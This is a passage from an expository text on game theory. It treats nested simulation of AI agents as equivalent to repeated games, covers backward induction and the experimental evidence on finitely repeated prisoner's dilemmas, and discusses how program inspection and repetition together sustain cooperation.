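Row gains from her plan to defect only if the agents who have watched exactly one meeting are the real ones. At δ = 0.9, she gets 5 if no simulation runs (a 10% chance), 6 if exactly one runs (a 9% chance), and 1 otherwise. Her average is 1.85, when she could have had 5. In a repeated game with the same δ, cooperating in the first round and defecting after that is also worth 1.85.

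### Why the two games are equivalent

The figures match for every strategy. The explanation starts with the order of play. Agents cannot act until the simulation they are watching has finished, so the deepest pair acts first, having seen nothing, like players in the first round of a repeated game. Each later pair has seen all the earlier meetings, and the real agents act last.

The number of meetings also has the same distribution in both games. The machine runs exactly k simulations with probability δᵏ(1 − δ), and a repeated game that continues with probability δ after each round lasts exactly k + 1 rounds with the same probability. The machine sets the number of simulations before anyone acts, but this makes no difference because the agents never know how many meetings remain. Recursive joint simulation is therefore a repeated game of uncertain length in which only the last round's payoffs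 count.

In an ordinary repeated game, every round counts toward the total payoff, and the discounted average gives the payoff from round k + 1 a weight of δᵏ(1 − δ). If only the last round counts, the payoff from round k + 1 counts with the probability that this round is the last, which is also δᵏ(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, the weights and the probabilities both begin 0.1, 0.09, 0.081. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games, and since equilibria depend only on expected payoffs, the equilibria are the same too.

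### The threshold from the inside

The argument so far takes the view of an outside observer of the whole arrangement. Kovarik and colleagues show that, for an agent inside it, the probability of being real is 1 − δ, however many meetings she has watched. The probability that she is n levels deep is δⁿ(1 − δ), which is also the probability that a repeated game will go on for exactly n more rounds.

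Suppose Column uses grim trigger, and Row has seen only cooperation and has probability δ of being in a simulation. If Row defects and is real, she gets 6. If she defects in a simulation, the real Column will learn of it and defect, so the real Row will get at most 1. Defecting is therefore worth at most 6(1 − δ) + δ, or 6 − 5δ, and cooperating is worth 5. Row should cooperate if δ is at least 1/5.

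Philosophers disagree about how someone should assign probabilities to her own place in the world when she can be in exactly the same state of knowledge several times. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, for example, someone is woken once or twice depending on a coin toss and cannot remember any earlier waking. Here a state of knowledge repeats only before the agents know how many simulations lie below them. When Row acts, she has watched a definite number of meetings, and no other Row in the nest has watched the same number. Two of the three standard methods then give the probabilities above. The third does not, but it also gives odd answers in ordinary repeated games. If a fair coin decides whether a game has one round or two, this method gives a player in the first round only a 1/3 chance of a second.

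As with ordinary repetition, Row does not have to choose between evidential and causal decision theory, because the real Column sees what she does in a simulation.

### What carries over

Because of this equivalence, the whole theory of repeated games, including the folk theorem and the results for three or more players, also applies to a single meeting. Kovarik and colleagues treat the agents as players who choose after watching the screen, so a threat that an agent would not want to carry out is as doubtful here as in a repeated game. An exact-match program, by contrast, carries out its threat regardless.

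A larger temptation again requires a higher δ. At the threshold of 1/5, the machine runs an average of only a quarter of a simulation per meeting. If the temptation payoff were 1,000 instead of 6, δ would have to be about 0.996, and the machine would run an average of about 249 simulations. In a repeated game, δ depends on how patient the players are and how likely they are to meet again. In nested simulation, someone can set δ directly, but a higher δ takes more computing time.

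The bad equilibria of repeated games carry over to nested simulation too. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to do little harm in practice, because players must agree to hand their decisions to agents that the machine can simulate, and they will do so only if they expect to gain. This argument is reasonable for games like the output market described earlier, where firms earn 7 each without the device and would not join an arrangement that gave them less. It is weaker in the prisoner's dilemma, where players get only 1 each without the device, so Column might accept an arrangement that gives him 1.1 and Row almost 5.8.

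### What the equivalence assumes

The agents must care only about the real outcome. If each simulated agent cared about the payoffs in its own simulated meeting, it would gain 1 by defecting whatever the other agent did, so it would face the ordinary dilemma. Kovarik and colleagues think the assumption is natural for AI agents, since their designers want results in the real world. They contrast their scheme with a story by the philosopher Adam Elga in which simulated copies of a villain, Dr. Evil, face torture unless they cooperate. That threat would not work on an agent that doesn't care what happens inside a simulation.

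The depth must also have no known limit. Suppose the machine succeeds with probability 0.8 on each of its first three attempts but never makes a fourth. The four possible rounds then have weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. Agents who have watched three meetings know that they are real and defect, so agents who have watched two have nothing to lose by defecting. The same reasoning then applies to agents who have watched one meeting or none. An uncertain limit can avoid this. Kovarik and colleagues imagine an overseer who must pull a lever for each new simulation and will lose patience at some unpredictable point. The chance of going deeper may then change from level to level, which corresponds to a repeated game with a changing discount factor.

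Above all, agents must be unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues argue that this is possible for a computer agent, because it perceives the world only through a stream of bits, and a simulation can supply the same stream. They are answering the objection that it is impossible in principle, for instance because a conscious agent would know that it was not a simulation. Even if some advanced AI could always tell the difference, many simpler programs clearly cannot. Kovarik and colleagues suggest asking which agents can be simulated without being able to tell, and whether any of those are capable enough for the task.

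Kovarik and colleagues take the practical difficulty more seriously. In their most favourable example, Alice and Bob would each give generously to a charity if the other did too. Each authorises a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf, and gives her a program that reads the amounts donated in the simulations nested below it and returns the amount to donate. Cecile runs the nested simulation and donates the amounts returned by the top-level programs. As long as her computer is secure, nothing in the programs' inputs reveals whether they are being simulated. But if the programs had to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would also need convincing copies of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues find it plausible that the difficulty rises sharply as an agent has more contact with the world, and they leave the problem open. The equivalence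 is therefore most useful for agents with narrow tasks and few sources of information.

### When each program runs its own simulations

Cecile's role requires trust. Without a common machine, each player's program would have to simulate the other's by itself, as Oesterheld's program described earlier does. That program cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise copies what the other program does. Researchers call such programs *grounded* because the chain of simulations always ends. This one is a version of tit-for-tat, and Oesterheld showed how to convert other strategies for two-player games in the same way if they respond only to the other player's last action.

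That restriction excludes grim trigger, which depends on the whole history. It also excludes "win-stay, lose-shift", because a player has to know her own last action to repeat it if the other player cooperated and change it if he defected. Excluding these strategies can matter even in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs 120, 75, 30 and 15 used earlier, tit-for-tat needs a δ of at least 0.75, while grim trigger needs only 0.5. The grounded version of tit-for-tat likewise sustains cooperation only if ε is at most 1/4.

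A program could learn more by running two simulations instead of one, but each of those would start two more, and so on. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if ε is below 1/2, such programs finish with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.01, they would run forever about 99% of the time. The same problem prevents a program from simulating both opponents in a three-player game.

### Shared random numbers

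Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. The fourth number is the first below 0.1, so each program treats the real meeting as the fourth round. To find out what happened in the third round, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the sequence without its first number. For the second round it removes the first two numbers, and for the first round it removes three. The sequence then starts with 0.04, so the programs act without simulating anything.

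This reproduces the three-level run in the table without a central machine. Each program can see the full history, so it can use grim trigger or any other strategy for the repeated game, and the folk theorem follows for any number of players. The programs need to store their results, because otherwise they repeat the same simulations so often that their average running time is infinite when ε is small, even though they are certain to finish.

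The players also have to coordinate on more than they did with the original grounded programs. Oesterheld told Filan (2026) that this is a drawback of the new method, in *49*, an episode of an AI safety podcast. If programs use different values of ε, they still finish, but the game no longer exactly matches a repeated game. Programs may also have to punish any use of private random numbers. Oesterheld's example is a thief who picks one of 20 items at random, when the others can stop the theft only by guarding that item.

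The players could create the shared sequence themselves from random numbers written into their programs, as with the shared coin flip described earlier. But numbers of finite length can generate only finitely many rounds, which brings back the problem of a known limit. Cooper and colleagues hope that if the numbers are long enough, working out which round is the last would take more effort than it is worth.

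### What fails without shared random numbers

If the programs have only private random numbers, each one simulates a different history. Row's program may simulate a defection while Column's simulates only cooperation. Oesterheld calls these histories "complete fiction" in his conversation with Filan, since the players have not been through them together.

In the payoff table used here, this matters little. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 5, whatever the other does, so average payoffs depend on how often each player defects and not on whether they defect at the same time. If Row defects with probability q, Column's program detects this and defects with probability (1 − ε)q. Row gains q and loses 5(1 − ε)q, so cooperation is stable if 1 − ε is at least 1/5, the usual threshold. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games in which the players'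 actions contribute separately to each payoff. It covers the payoffs above the minimax that players can reach by randomising independently.

In other games timing matters, even with two players. Suppose Row has $3 and can keep it or send it to Column, which doubles it to $6. Column can then be greedy and keep everything, or be fair and return $4. If Row's program simulates Column's once and sends the money only if the simulated result is fair, Column does best to be greedy a quarter of the time. He averages $2.25, more than the $2 he gets by always being fair, because the simulation is often fair when he is about to be greedy. Row can prevent this by running his program twice and requiring a fair result both times. She can do so safely if his program returns the money without simulating hers. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovarík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) shows that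 one-sided simulation improves the outcome for both players in some games and leaves both worse off in others.

With three players, extra simulation may not be enough, however much is added. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. If only one defects, she gets 14 and the others get nothing. The others can stop her only if they each hire a lawyer, which leaves all three pirates with 9. One lawyer is not enough, because a robbed pirate cannot pay the fee.

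Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout each set of simulations. The other two each detect the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of what she really does. Even if they detect it that often, both hire lawyers only 9 times in 16. She averages 10.75, so she prefers this to cooperating. Defecting instead of hiring lawyers would not deter her either, since she would still average about 10.66.

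More elaborate programs cannot fix this if they can get information about one another only by running each other. Cooper and colleagues assign each program a round, according to how deep its simulations go, and show that only programs in later rounds can detect a deviation. Suppose the first pirate's program defects from round n on, where n is the latest round it reaches or passes with a probability of at least 3/4. To deter this, the second pirate's program must get past round n with a probability of at least 3/4. But the second pirate's program could then defect from round n + 1 on, and to deter that, the first pirate's program would have to get past round n + 1 with a probability of at least 3/4. This is impossible, because n is the latest round it reaches or passes with that probability.

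The pirates could all get 10 without shared random numbers by submitting exact-match programs. Both punishers would then compare the same fixed text and reach the same verdict, whereas with private simulations each would see a separate sample of what the suspect might do. Exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared random numbers is still an open question.

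## Final interactions: where repetition fails and inspection does not

In a repeated game, players can punish a defection only in later rounds. A *final interaction* is an encounter after which nothing the players value depends on how they behaved in it, so they cannot be punished for defecting. The last of a thousand meetings is final, and if the players know which meeting is the last, cooperation can fail in the other 999 as well.

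### Backward induction

Suppose Row and Column will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, and both know this. The tenth round is like a single meeting, so both defect in it, whatever happened before. Both know this will happen, so cooperating in the ninth round earns them nothing later, and each gains 1 by defecting. The same argument applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. This reasoning is called *backward induction*. Each player ends up with 10 over the ten rounds, when each could have had 50.

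The players' best responses lead to the same result. If Column uses grim trigger for all ten rounds, Row gets 50 by doing the same and 51 by defecting only in the tenth. If both plan to defect in the tenth, they get 46 each, but Row can get 47 by starting in the ninth. If Column does the same, they get 42 each. Each step gains 1 for the player who takes it first and leaves both with 4 less than before once the other matches it, and a longer game only adds more steps.

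Cooperation would fail even if players could make empty threats, which backward induction rules out by requiring them to act in their own interest after every possible history. In the last round in which either player would still cooperate, that player could gain 1 by defecting. The other could not punish her for it, because she was only going to get 1 in each later round and can guarantee herself that much by defecting. Both players therefore defect in every round of any Nash equilibrium. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, adds that this is still true if the players can communicate or follow private recommendations.

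Cooperation can unravel in this way even in a game that never ends. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe an endlessly repeated dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0 and exploiting a cooperator pays 5. Grim trigger requires a δ of at least 3/5 to sustain cooperation. But the players' δ starts near 1 and slowly falls towards 1/2, so from some round on they cannot cooperate. That removes their reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. If exploiting a cooperator pays 4 instead, the threshold is 1/2, δ always stays above it, and cooperation can survive. Benoît and Krishna conclude that the length of a game matters less than whether players still face a serious enough threat late in the game.

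### How people play games of known length

In practice, people cooperate a good deal in games of known length. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one at New York University (NYU). The NYU students played 20 or 30 games, with partners randomly reassigned after each game. Each student played either only four-round games or only eight-round games, and knew which. Mutual cooperation paid each player 51 and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" version, a player who exploited a cooperator got 63 and the victim got 22. In the "difficult" version, these payoffs were 87 and 5. The table shows the percentage of students who cooperated.

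| | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficult, 4 rounds** | 29.1 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| **Easy, 4 rounds** | 49.0 | 45.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| **Difficult, 8 rounds** | 49.3 | 57.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| **Easy, 8 rounds** | 79.7 | 88.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

Experienced players almost never cooperated in the last round, but experience made them more cooperative in the first round of the easy eight-round game, the opposite of what backward induction suggests.

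Embrey and colleagues explain this by the strategies that people learn. Most players end up with a *threshold strategy*, cooperating until a round they have chosen in advance, as long as the other player does too, and defecting from then on. Beginners often switch back and forth instead. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted some threshold strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. Cooperation in early rounds increased as players stopped defecting haphazardly, but players also began to plan their defection for earlier rounds. Among pairs whose cooperation survived the first round, the most common round for it to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. These opposing trends explain why earlier experimenters had disagreed about whether experience makes people defect sooner.

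The unravelling can be very slow. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each student learned from experience and used the results to simulate much longer sequences of games. After 1,000 easy eight-round games, the simulated players still cooperated in the early rounds, but only about 20% cooperated in the fourth round and 1% in the last. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%.

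People cooperate more in longer games, and extra rounds seem to encourage this mainly by making cooperation more valuable. Another common explanation is that people find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by choosing payoffs that made cooperating equally risky in an easy four-round game and a difficult eight-round game. In both, a player who expects her partner either to use grim trigger or to defect always should prefer grim trigger herself if she thinks her partner is at least 41% likely to use it. The longer game requires more steps of reasoning, but first-round cooperation was about the same in both, mostly between 40% and 60%. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, the 41% threshold becomes 1/(4(N − 1)) for a game of N rounds, which is 25% for two rounds and about 3% for ten.

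Ariel Rubinstein has argued that people see even a short game of known length as if it were endless, so the theory of endless games should apply to it. Benoît and Krishna object that this theory gives no particular reason to expect the defections that typically occur near the end. The sharp drop in cooperation in the last round of the experiments supports their objection.

### Four ways to delay the collapse

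Theorists have found four main ways for cooperation to survive in a game of known length, each of which changes an assumption of the backward-induction argument. But none gives a player a reason to cooperate in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma if she knows it is the last and takes every gain available to her.

#### A second equilibrium in the base game

Suppose each player can also choose to sue, and that a lawsuit by either leaves both with −1. If both sue, neither can do better by changing alone, so the base game now has two equilibria, mutual defection and mutual lawsuits. In a two-round game, the players can agree to cooperate in the first round, then defect in the second if nobody cheated or sue if somebody did. A player who cheats gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in the second, so both cooperate in the first. The threat to sue is credible because suing is a best response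 when the other player sues.

Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved a folk theorem based on this idea in *Finitely Repeated Games*. Under weak conditions, players' average payoffs can come as close as they like to any feasible and individually rational payoffs if the game is long enough. The proof required each player to have at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the base game. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, Smith (1995) found that only one player needs to have them at the start, if varying that player's conduct then gives another player something to lose, and so on until this holds for every player.

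In the last round, the players must still play an equilibrium of the base game, so they defect or sue. The method does not work at all in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because that game has only one equilibrium.

#### Doubt about the other player

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that cooperation can also survive if players are slightly unsure about each other's options, motives or behaviour. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the game has 1,000 rounds, and Row thinks there is a 1% chance that Column plays grim trigger on principle and a 99% chance that he is as selfish as she is.

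Suppose nobody has defected and 150 rounds remain. If Row defects now, she gets at most 6 in this round and 1 in each of the other 149, for a total of 155. She could instead cooperate until Column defects or the last round arrives, and defect from then on. This gets her 751 if he is committed and at least 149 if he is selfish, since the worst he can do is defect immediately. Her expected total is at least 0.01 × 751 + 0.99 × 149, or just over 155, so she should cooperate. She has even more reason to cooperate when more rounds remain.

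A selfish Column knows that defecting would reveal that he is not committed, and that Row would defect from then on. He therefore imitates the committed type as long as he is sure that she will cooperate in the next round. Both players cooperate for at least the first 850 rounds, even though Column is almost certainly selfish. In a game of a million rounds, they would be certain to cooperate until only 150 remained.

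In the last round, a selfish Column has no reason to keep up the pretence, and Row defects whichever type Column is. It is also unclear how much of people's actual cooperation this theory explains. Embrey and colleagues found that removing the most cooperative students from their simulations sped up the unravelling of cooperation only to a limited extent.

#### Limited memory

Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, keeps the players selfish and fully informed but limits how complicated their strategies can be. He models each player as an *automaton*, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state sets the player's action, and the other player's action determines the next state. Grim trigger needs only two states, one for before any defection and one for after. But a player who wants to cooperate for N − 1 rounds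 and defect in the last must count the rounds, which takes N states. If both players have at least two states but fewer than N, neither can improve on grim trigger, and they cooperate to the end.

Neyman explains in his survey that, in long enough games, players can come close to the payoffs of full cooperation even if they have N² or N³ states, far more than they need to count the rounds. As Halpern and Pass (2014) explain in *Algorithmic Rationality*, the players use up this memory in equilibrium by starting with a series of random actions that they then have to remember. If the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the game, the players defect throughout.

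Halpern and Pass find these strategies too complicated to explain why people cooperate. They suggest instead that keeping track of the round number slightly reduces a player's payoff. With the payoffs in the table and a δ of 0.9, defecting in the last of 50 rounds has a present value of only about 0.006. If counting reduces the payoff by more than that, two players using tit-for-tat are in equilibrium, and they cooperate even in the last round. If memory reduces only one player's payoff, the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. Halpern and Pass propose testing the idea by showing players a counter of the rounds that remain, like the lap counters used in competitive swimming.

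Limited memory is thus the only fix that can keep selfish players cooperating through the last round, and it works only because they cannot tell that the round is the last or do not find it worthwhile to keep track. It does little for computer programs, because 20 bits of memory are enough to count to a million.

#### Settling for almost the best

*Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980) studied firms that are satisfied with earning close to what their best response would earn. In a hundred-round dilemma, a player facing grim trigger can gain at most 1, by defecting in the last round. That adds 0.01 per round to an average of 5. If both players are willing to ignore such a small gain, they can cooperate throughout.

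But the gain no longer looks small in the last round, where it is 1 out of a possible 6. If the players reconsider before every round and overlook gains of up to 0.1 per remaining round, they can cooperate as long as at least ten rounds remain, and they defect in the last nine. People behave similarly in experiments. Embrey and colleagues estimate that in the easy eight-round game, many students cooperated for longer than was best for them but lost little by doing so.

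### Meetings that are final from the start

The four rescues can keep players cooperating in the rounds before a known end, but there are no earlier rounds when two strangers meet once and leave no record of what they did. A selfish player then has no reason to cooperate, unless the strangers can inspect each other's programs and both submit the exact-match program.

Inspection also stops a game of known length from unravelling. Suppose the players submit programs for all ten rounds at once. If the texts match, both programs cooperate in every round, including the last, and each player gets 50. If the texts differ, both defect throughout, so a player who planned to cheat in the last round would get 10 instead of 51. Block and Levine show that inspection doesn't have to be very reliable in a long game if players combine it with ordinary punishment.

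### A betrayal that disarms the victim

An interaction can also become final because of what a player does in it. If a firm bankrupts its rival or an army destroys its enemy's weapons, the victim may be unable to retaliate. The threshold for grim trigger can be misleading here, because the players might otherwise have kept interacting indefinitely.

Suppose Row can eliminate Column by defecting once while Column cooperates. She gets 6 in that round and w in every later round. Continued mutual cooperation gives her 5 per round, so it is at least as good for her if 5 ≥ 6(1 − δ) + δw. If w is 1, the threshold for δ is the usual 1/5. If w is 4, the threshold rises to 1/2. If w is 5 or more, she prefers to defect at every δ below 1.

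Patience can even make such a betrayal more attractive. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* studies firms that can fight a price war until one of them goes bankrupt. A patient firm cares more about losing the benefits of cooperation, but it also gives more weight to the monopoly profits that follow the war relative to the war's temporary cost. Suppose a firm can eliminate its rival by earning nothing for five rounds, after which it earns 8 per round. On average, the war is worth 8δ⁵ per round, compared with 5 from cooperating, so the firm fights if δ is above about 0.91. The war is worth 2.6 at δ = 0.8 and 6.2 at δ = 0.95.

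Under inspection, the intended victim's program can read the plan before the attack begins. This deters the attacker if a prepared victim can defend itself well enough that attacking earns less than cooperating. Reading the plan does not help if the attacker can secure the spoils whatever the victim does, since no folk theorem implies that the attacker will accept less.

### One round that outweighs the future

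A round can also be final in effect, even if many others follow, because the stakes are so high that nothing in the later rounds matters by comparison. Suppose δ is 0.9 and every payoff in the current round is K times its normal size, while all later rounds are normal. By defecting against a cooperator, Row gets 6K instead of 5K, so she gains K. Permanent punishment costs her 4δ/(1 − δ) in later rounds, which is 36 at this δ, as before. Grim trigger therefore holds only if K is at most 36. No harsher punishment is available, because permanent defection already holds Row to her minimax payoff. The limit depends steeply on δ:

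| δ | Highest stakes at which grim trigger holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times normal |
| 0.8 | 16 times normal |
| 0.9 | 36 times normal |
| 0.99 | 396 times normal |

Unlike a known end, a single round of this kind need not undo cooperation in the other rounds. If the players see it coming, they can agree to defect in that round without treating defection as an offence, and cooperate before and after. But at K = 100, each then gets 100 in that round instead of 500. This loss of 400 is ten times the present value of what each would gain by cooperating in every round of a normal game.

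Sometimes the players can divide the stakes. If they can split a round with K = 100 into three equal parts and play them one after another, Row gains about 33 by defecting in any one of them. Even in the third part, this is less than the 36 she would lose later, so they can cooperate throughout. Buyers and sellers do something similar when they deliver and pay in instalments. This is impossible if the decision cannot be divided, as with a surprise attack.

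The size of a round matters only relative to what the players expect afterwards. If every later round had a 2% chance of also being 100 times normal size, Row would expect to lose about 107 by defecting now, so would cooperate.

Under inspection, the punishment comes in the same round as the offence and at the same stakes. If Column submits the exact-match program, Row gets 5K by submitting it too and at most K by submitting anything else. Cooperation requires 5K to be at least K, and K cancels out, so the condition is the same however high the stakes are. The stakes don't affect the nested simulations described earlier either, because all the payoffs come from the real meeting, and multiplying them by K leaves the threshold for δ at 1/5.

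### What inspection requires in a last round

This advantage depends on the order of events. In Block and Levine's model, the players first commit to how they will act on whatever they learn about each other. They then learn something about each other's commitments, and finally they act.

If Column's program reads Row's only after acting, Column can discover that Row cheated him but can respond only in a later round. Inspection then provides only a very good record of past conduct, which is no use in a final interaction because there is no later round.

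Row must also be unable to change her program after Column's program has read it. She would gain K by replacing an exact-match program with one that defects, so higher stakes require a stronger commitment, just as a larger temptation payoff does. Suppose breaking into the computer that holds her program would lower her payoff by 50. She would leave the program alone at normal stakes, but break in at 1,000 times normal. In a final interaction, Column cannot punish her for tampering.

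The text must also contain everything that determines the action. If it instructs the program to prompt its owner for a move just before acting, identical texts do not guarantee cooperation, because Row can still answer "defect".

Kovarik and colleagues point out that theories of program games usually treat only the people who submit the programs as players. The programs make no choices. Cooperation in a last round depends on this, because a program that could change its action after the inspection would be in the same position as a player in a single meeting. If it were designed to maximize its owner's payoff, it would defect.

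## Imperfect inspection, and combining it with repetition

Two exact-match programs can cooperate even in a last round because neither ever treats a different program as a copy of itself. Most real inspection is less reliable. Suppose each program compares the other with itself, cooperates if it finds a match, and defects otherwise. If Row submits a different program, Column's program detects the difference only with probability q, the *detection probability*.

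Row gets 5 by submitting the agreed program. If she submits "always defect", she gets 6 when Column's program misses the difference and 1 when it notices, which averages 6 − 5q. She has no reason to deviate if

5 ≥ 6 − 5q, or equivalently q ≥ 1/5.

With other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), which is the grim-trigger threshold with q in place of δ. Under grim trigger, δ is the total weight of the rounds in which a deviator faces a defector, and here q is the probability that she faces one.

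The temptation payoff, which had no effect under perfect inspection, now matters as much as it does under repetition. If T is 1,000, even an inspection that misses one deviation in a hundred is too weak. Raising all the payoffs together still makes no difference. An inspection that catches one deviation in five is therefore good enough for a final meeting at any stakes, unless higher stakes lead Row to hide her plans better.

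Row's decision depends on what she believes q to be. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses such beliefs to explain why people cooperate with strangers they meet once. A "translucent" player intends to cooperate. She believes that if she switched to defecting, the other player would notice with probability α and defect too. She also believes the other player will otherwise cooperate with probability β. If cooperating lowers her payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, she should cooperate only if αβb exceeds c. In the payoff table c is 1 and b is 5, so αβ must exceed 1/5. If β is 1/2, α must exceed 2/5.

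Laboratory subjects who play anonymously over computers cannot read each other's faces, but Capraro and Halpern suggest that subjects bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory. They cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. On this account, subjects cooperate because they mistakenly believe that others can see through them, so cooperation should decline as they learn that nobody can.

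### False alarms

An inspection can also wrongly report a difference between two identical programs. Let p be the probability of such a false alarm, and suppose that the two programs err independently. If both players submit the agreed program, each cooperates with probability 1 − p, and each averages 5 − 4p. Block and Levine show that the condition for cooperation becomes

5 − 4p ≥ 6 − 5q, or equivalently q ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5.

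If p is 0.1, honest players average 4.6 and q must be at least 0.28. If p is 0.5, they average 3 and q must be at least 0.6.

False alarms do more damage in a repeated game that relies on permanent punishment. Suppose that after each round both players see the same report, that it wrongly indicates a defection 1% of the time, and that they defect for ever after the first bad report. A false alarm will eventually occur if the game goes on long enough. The players then average

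1 + 4(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δp),

which is about 4.67 at δ = 0.9 and only 3.01 at δ = 0.99. Patient players do worse because they give more weight to the rounds after cooperation has collapsed. In a single meeting with the same false-alarm rate, inspection yields 4.96. Players in a repeated game can reduce the loss by returning to cooperation after a limited punishment, but then each punishment deters less.

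### Using both at once

Block and Levine regard inspection and repetition as complements. To see why, suppose the game has no known end and both players submit a program that always defects if it detects a difference and otherwise plays grim trigger. If Row submits "always defect", she gets the temptation payoff only if she escapes detection, and then only in the first round. She averages 1 + 5(1 − δ)(1 − q), so she has no reason to do this if

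(1 − δ)(1 − q) ≤ 4/5.

Neither repetition alone at δ = 0.1 nor inspection alone at q = 0.12 can sustain cooperation, but the two together can, because 0.9 × 0.88 is just under 0.8.

The combination helps much more in a game of known length, where backward induction prevents repetition alone from sustaining cooperation. Block and Levine start with two rounds and no false alarms. Each player submits a program that plays tit-for-tat if it finds no difference between the two programs and defects in both rounds otherwise. Two such programs earn their owners 10 each over the two rounds. Row's best deviation is to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second. She gets 11 if Column's program does not detect the difference. If it does, which happens with probability q, it defects in both rounds, and she gets 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Her average total is 11 − 10q, so the players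 can sustain cooperation if q is at least 1/10, half of what a single meeting requires.

In a longer game, Row's most tempting plan is still to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Her earlier moves cannot reveal this plan, but an inspection of her program before the first round can. If it does, Column's program defects in every round. In a ten-round game, Row gets 50 if she submits the honest program. If she plans to defect at the end, she gets 51 if she escapes detection, a gain of 1, and 9 if she does not, a loss of 41.

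For a game of N rounds, with N at least 2, the condition is

q ≥ 1/(4N + 2).

The threshold is about 2.4% for ten rounds and 0.25% for a hundred. The formula does not apply to a single meeting, where a detected defector gets 1 instead of starting with a 0, so the threshold is 1/5 rather than the 1/6 the formula would give.

Repetition increases what a deviator can lose, and inspection lets others punish her for a plan before she carries it out.

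Block and Levine assume that inspection happens before the first round. They report that Block, in a 2013 paper, allowed later inspection and found that it must be more reliable. In the ten-round game, if Column's program reads Row's just before the sixth round, fewer rounds of cooperation are left to lose, so q must be at least 1/22, or 4.5%. If the inspection happens just before the last round, q must be at least 1/5 again.

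These low thresholds also depend on false alarms being rare. With ten rounds and a false-alarm rate p of 1%, q must be at least 4.2% instead of 2.4%. In a very long game, q must be at least 1 − (1 − p)², or roughly 2p, because two honest players lose their relationship if either program raises a false alarm, whereas a deviator can write her program to ignore its own alarms. An inspection that catches 3% of deviators and falsely accuses 2% of honest players is therefore too weak for this scheme, however long the game. Block and Levine's main theorem shows that milder punishments can fix this.

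### When past play is hard to see

The theorem concerns repeated games with *private* monitoring, where each player sees a different noisy signal of what the others did. For example, a shop that loses customers may not know whether a rival has secretly cut its prices or demand has fallen, and the rival does not know how many customers the shop has lost.

Private monitoring undermines simple threats. Suppose both players use grim trigger and Row receives a bad report about Column after the first round. She knows his strategy was to cooperate in that round, so she can infer the report is wrong. He has probably received a good report about her and will go on cooperating. If she starts the punishment, she gains 1 now but will probably lose his cooperation later. A patient Row would rather ignore the report. But if players ignore bad reports, nothing deters them from defecting. A public report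 avoids this problem because both players see it and expect each other to start punishing.

*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) nevertheless proved that the folk theorem holds for nearly all two-player games of this kind, even if the players cannot communicate, as long as each can receive enough different signals. Many earlier proofs used *belief-free equilibria*, in which each player's strategy is a best response whatever the other has seen. These equilibria typically require players to be exactly indifferent between actions, so that they are willing to respond to their signals as the strategy prescribes.

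Block and Levine doubt that people play like this, and two later results support their doubt. In *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, Heller (2017) showed that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, because small changes in how potential opponents behave can upset them. The second result uses a stricter standard, *Blackwell equilibrium*, which requires a strategy to remain optimal at every δ close enough to 1, so players need not know δ exactly. According to *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025), when the players' signals err independently, the only such equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round. Hitoshi Matsushima proved a folk theorem for the same setting in 2004, but his strategies do not have to remain optimal across a range of discount factors.

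#### How much noise patience can overcome

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, measured the trade-off between patience and accurate monitoring. They proved that in any equilibrium, a player's average gain from a deviation can be no larger than

√(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals, and payoff variance measures how much a player's payoff fluctuates in equilibrium. Rewards and punishments require the payoff to fluctuate somewhat, and they can deter a deviation only if it changes the signal probabilities.

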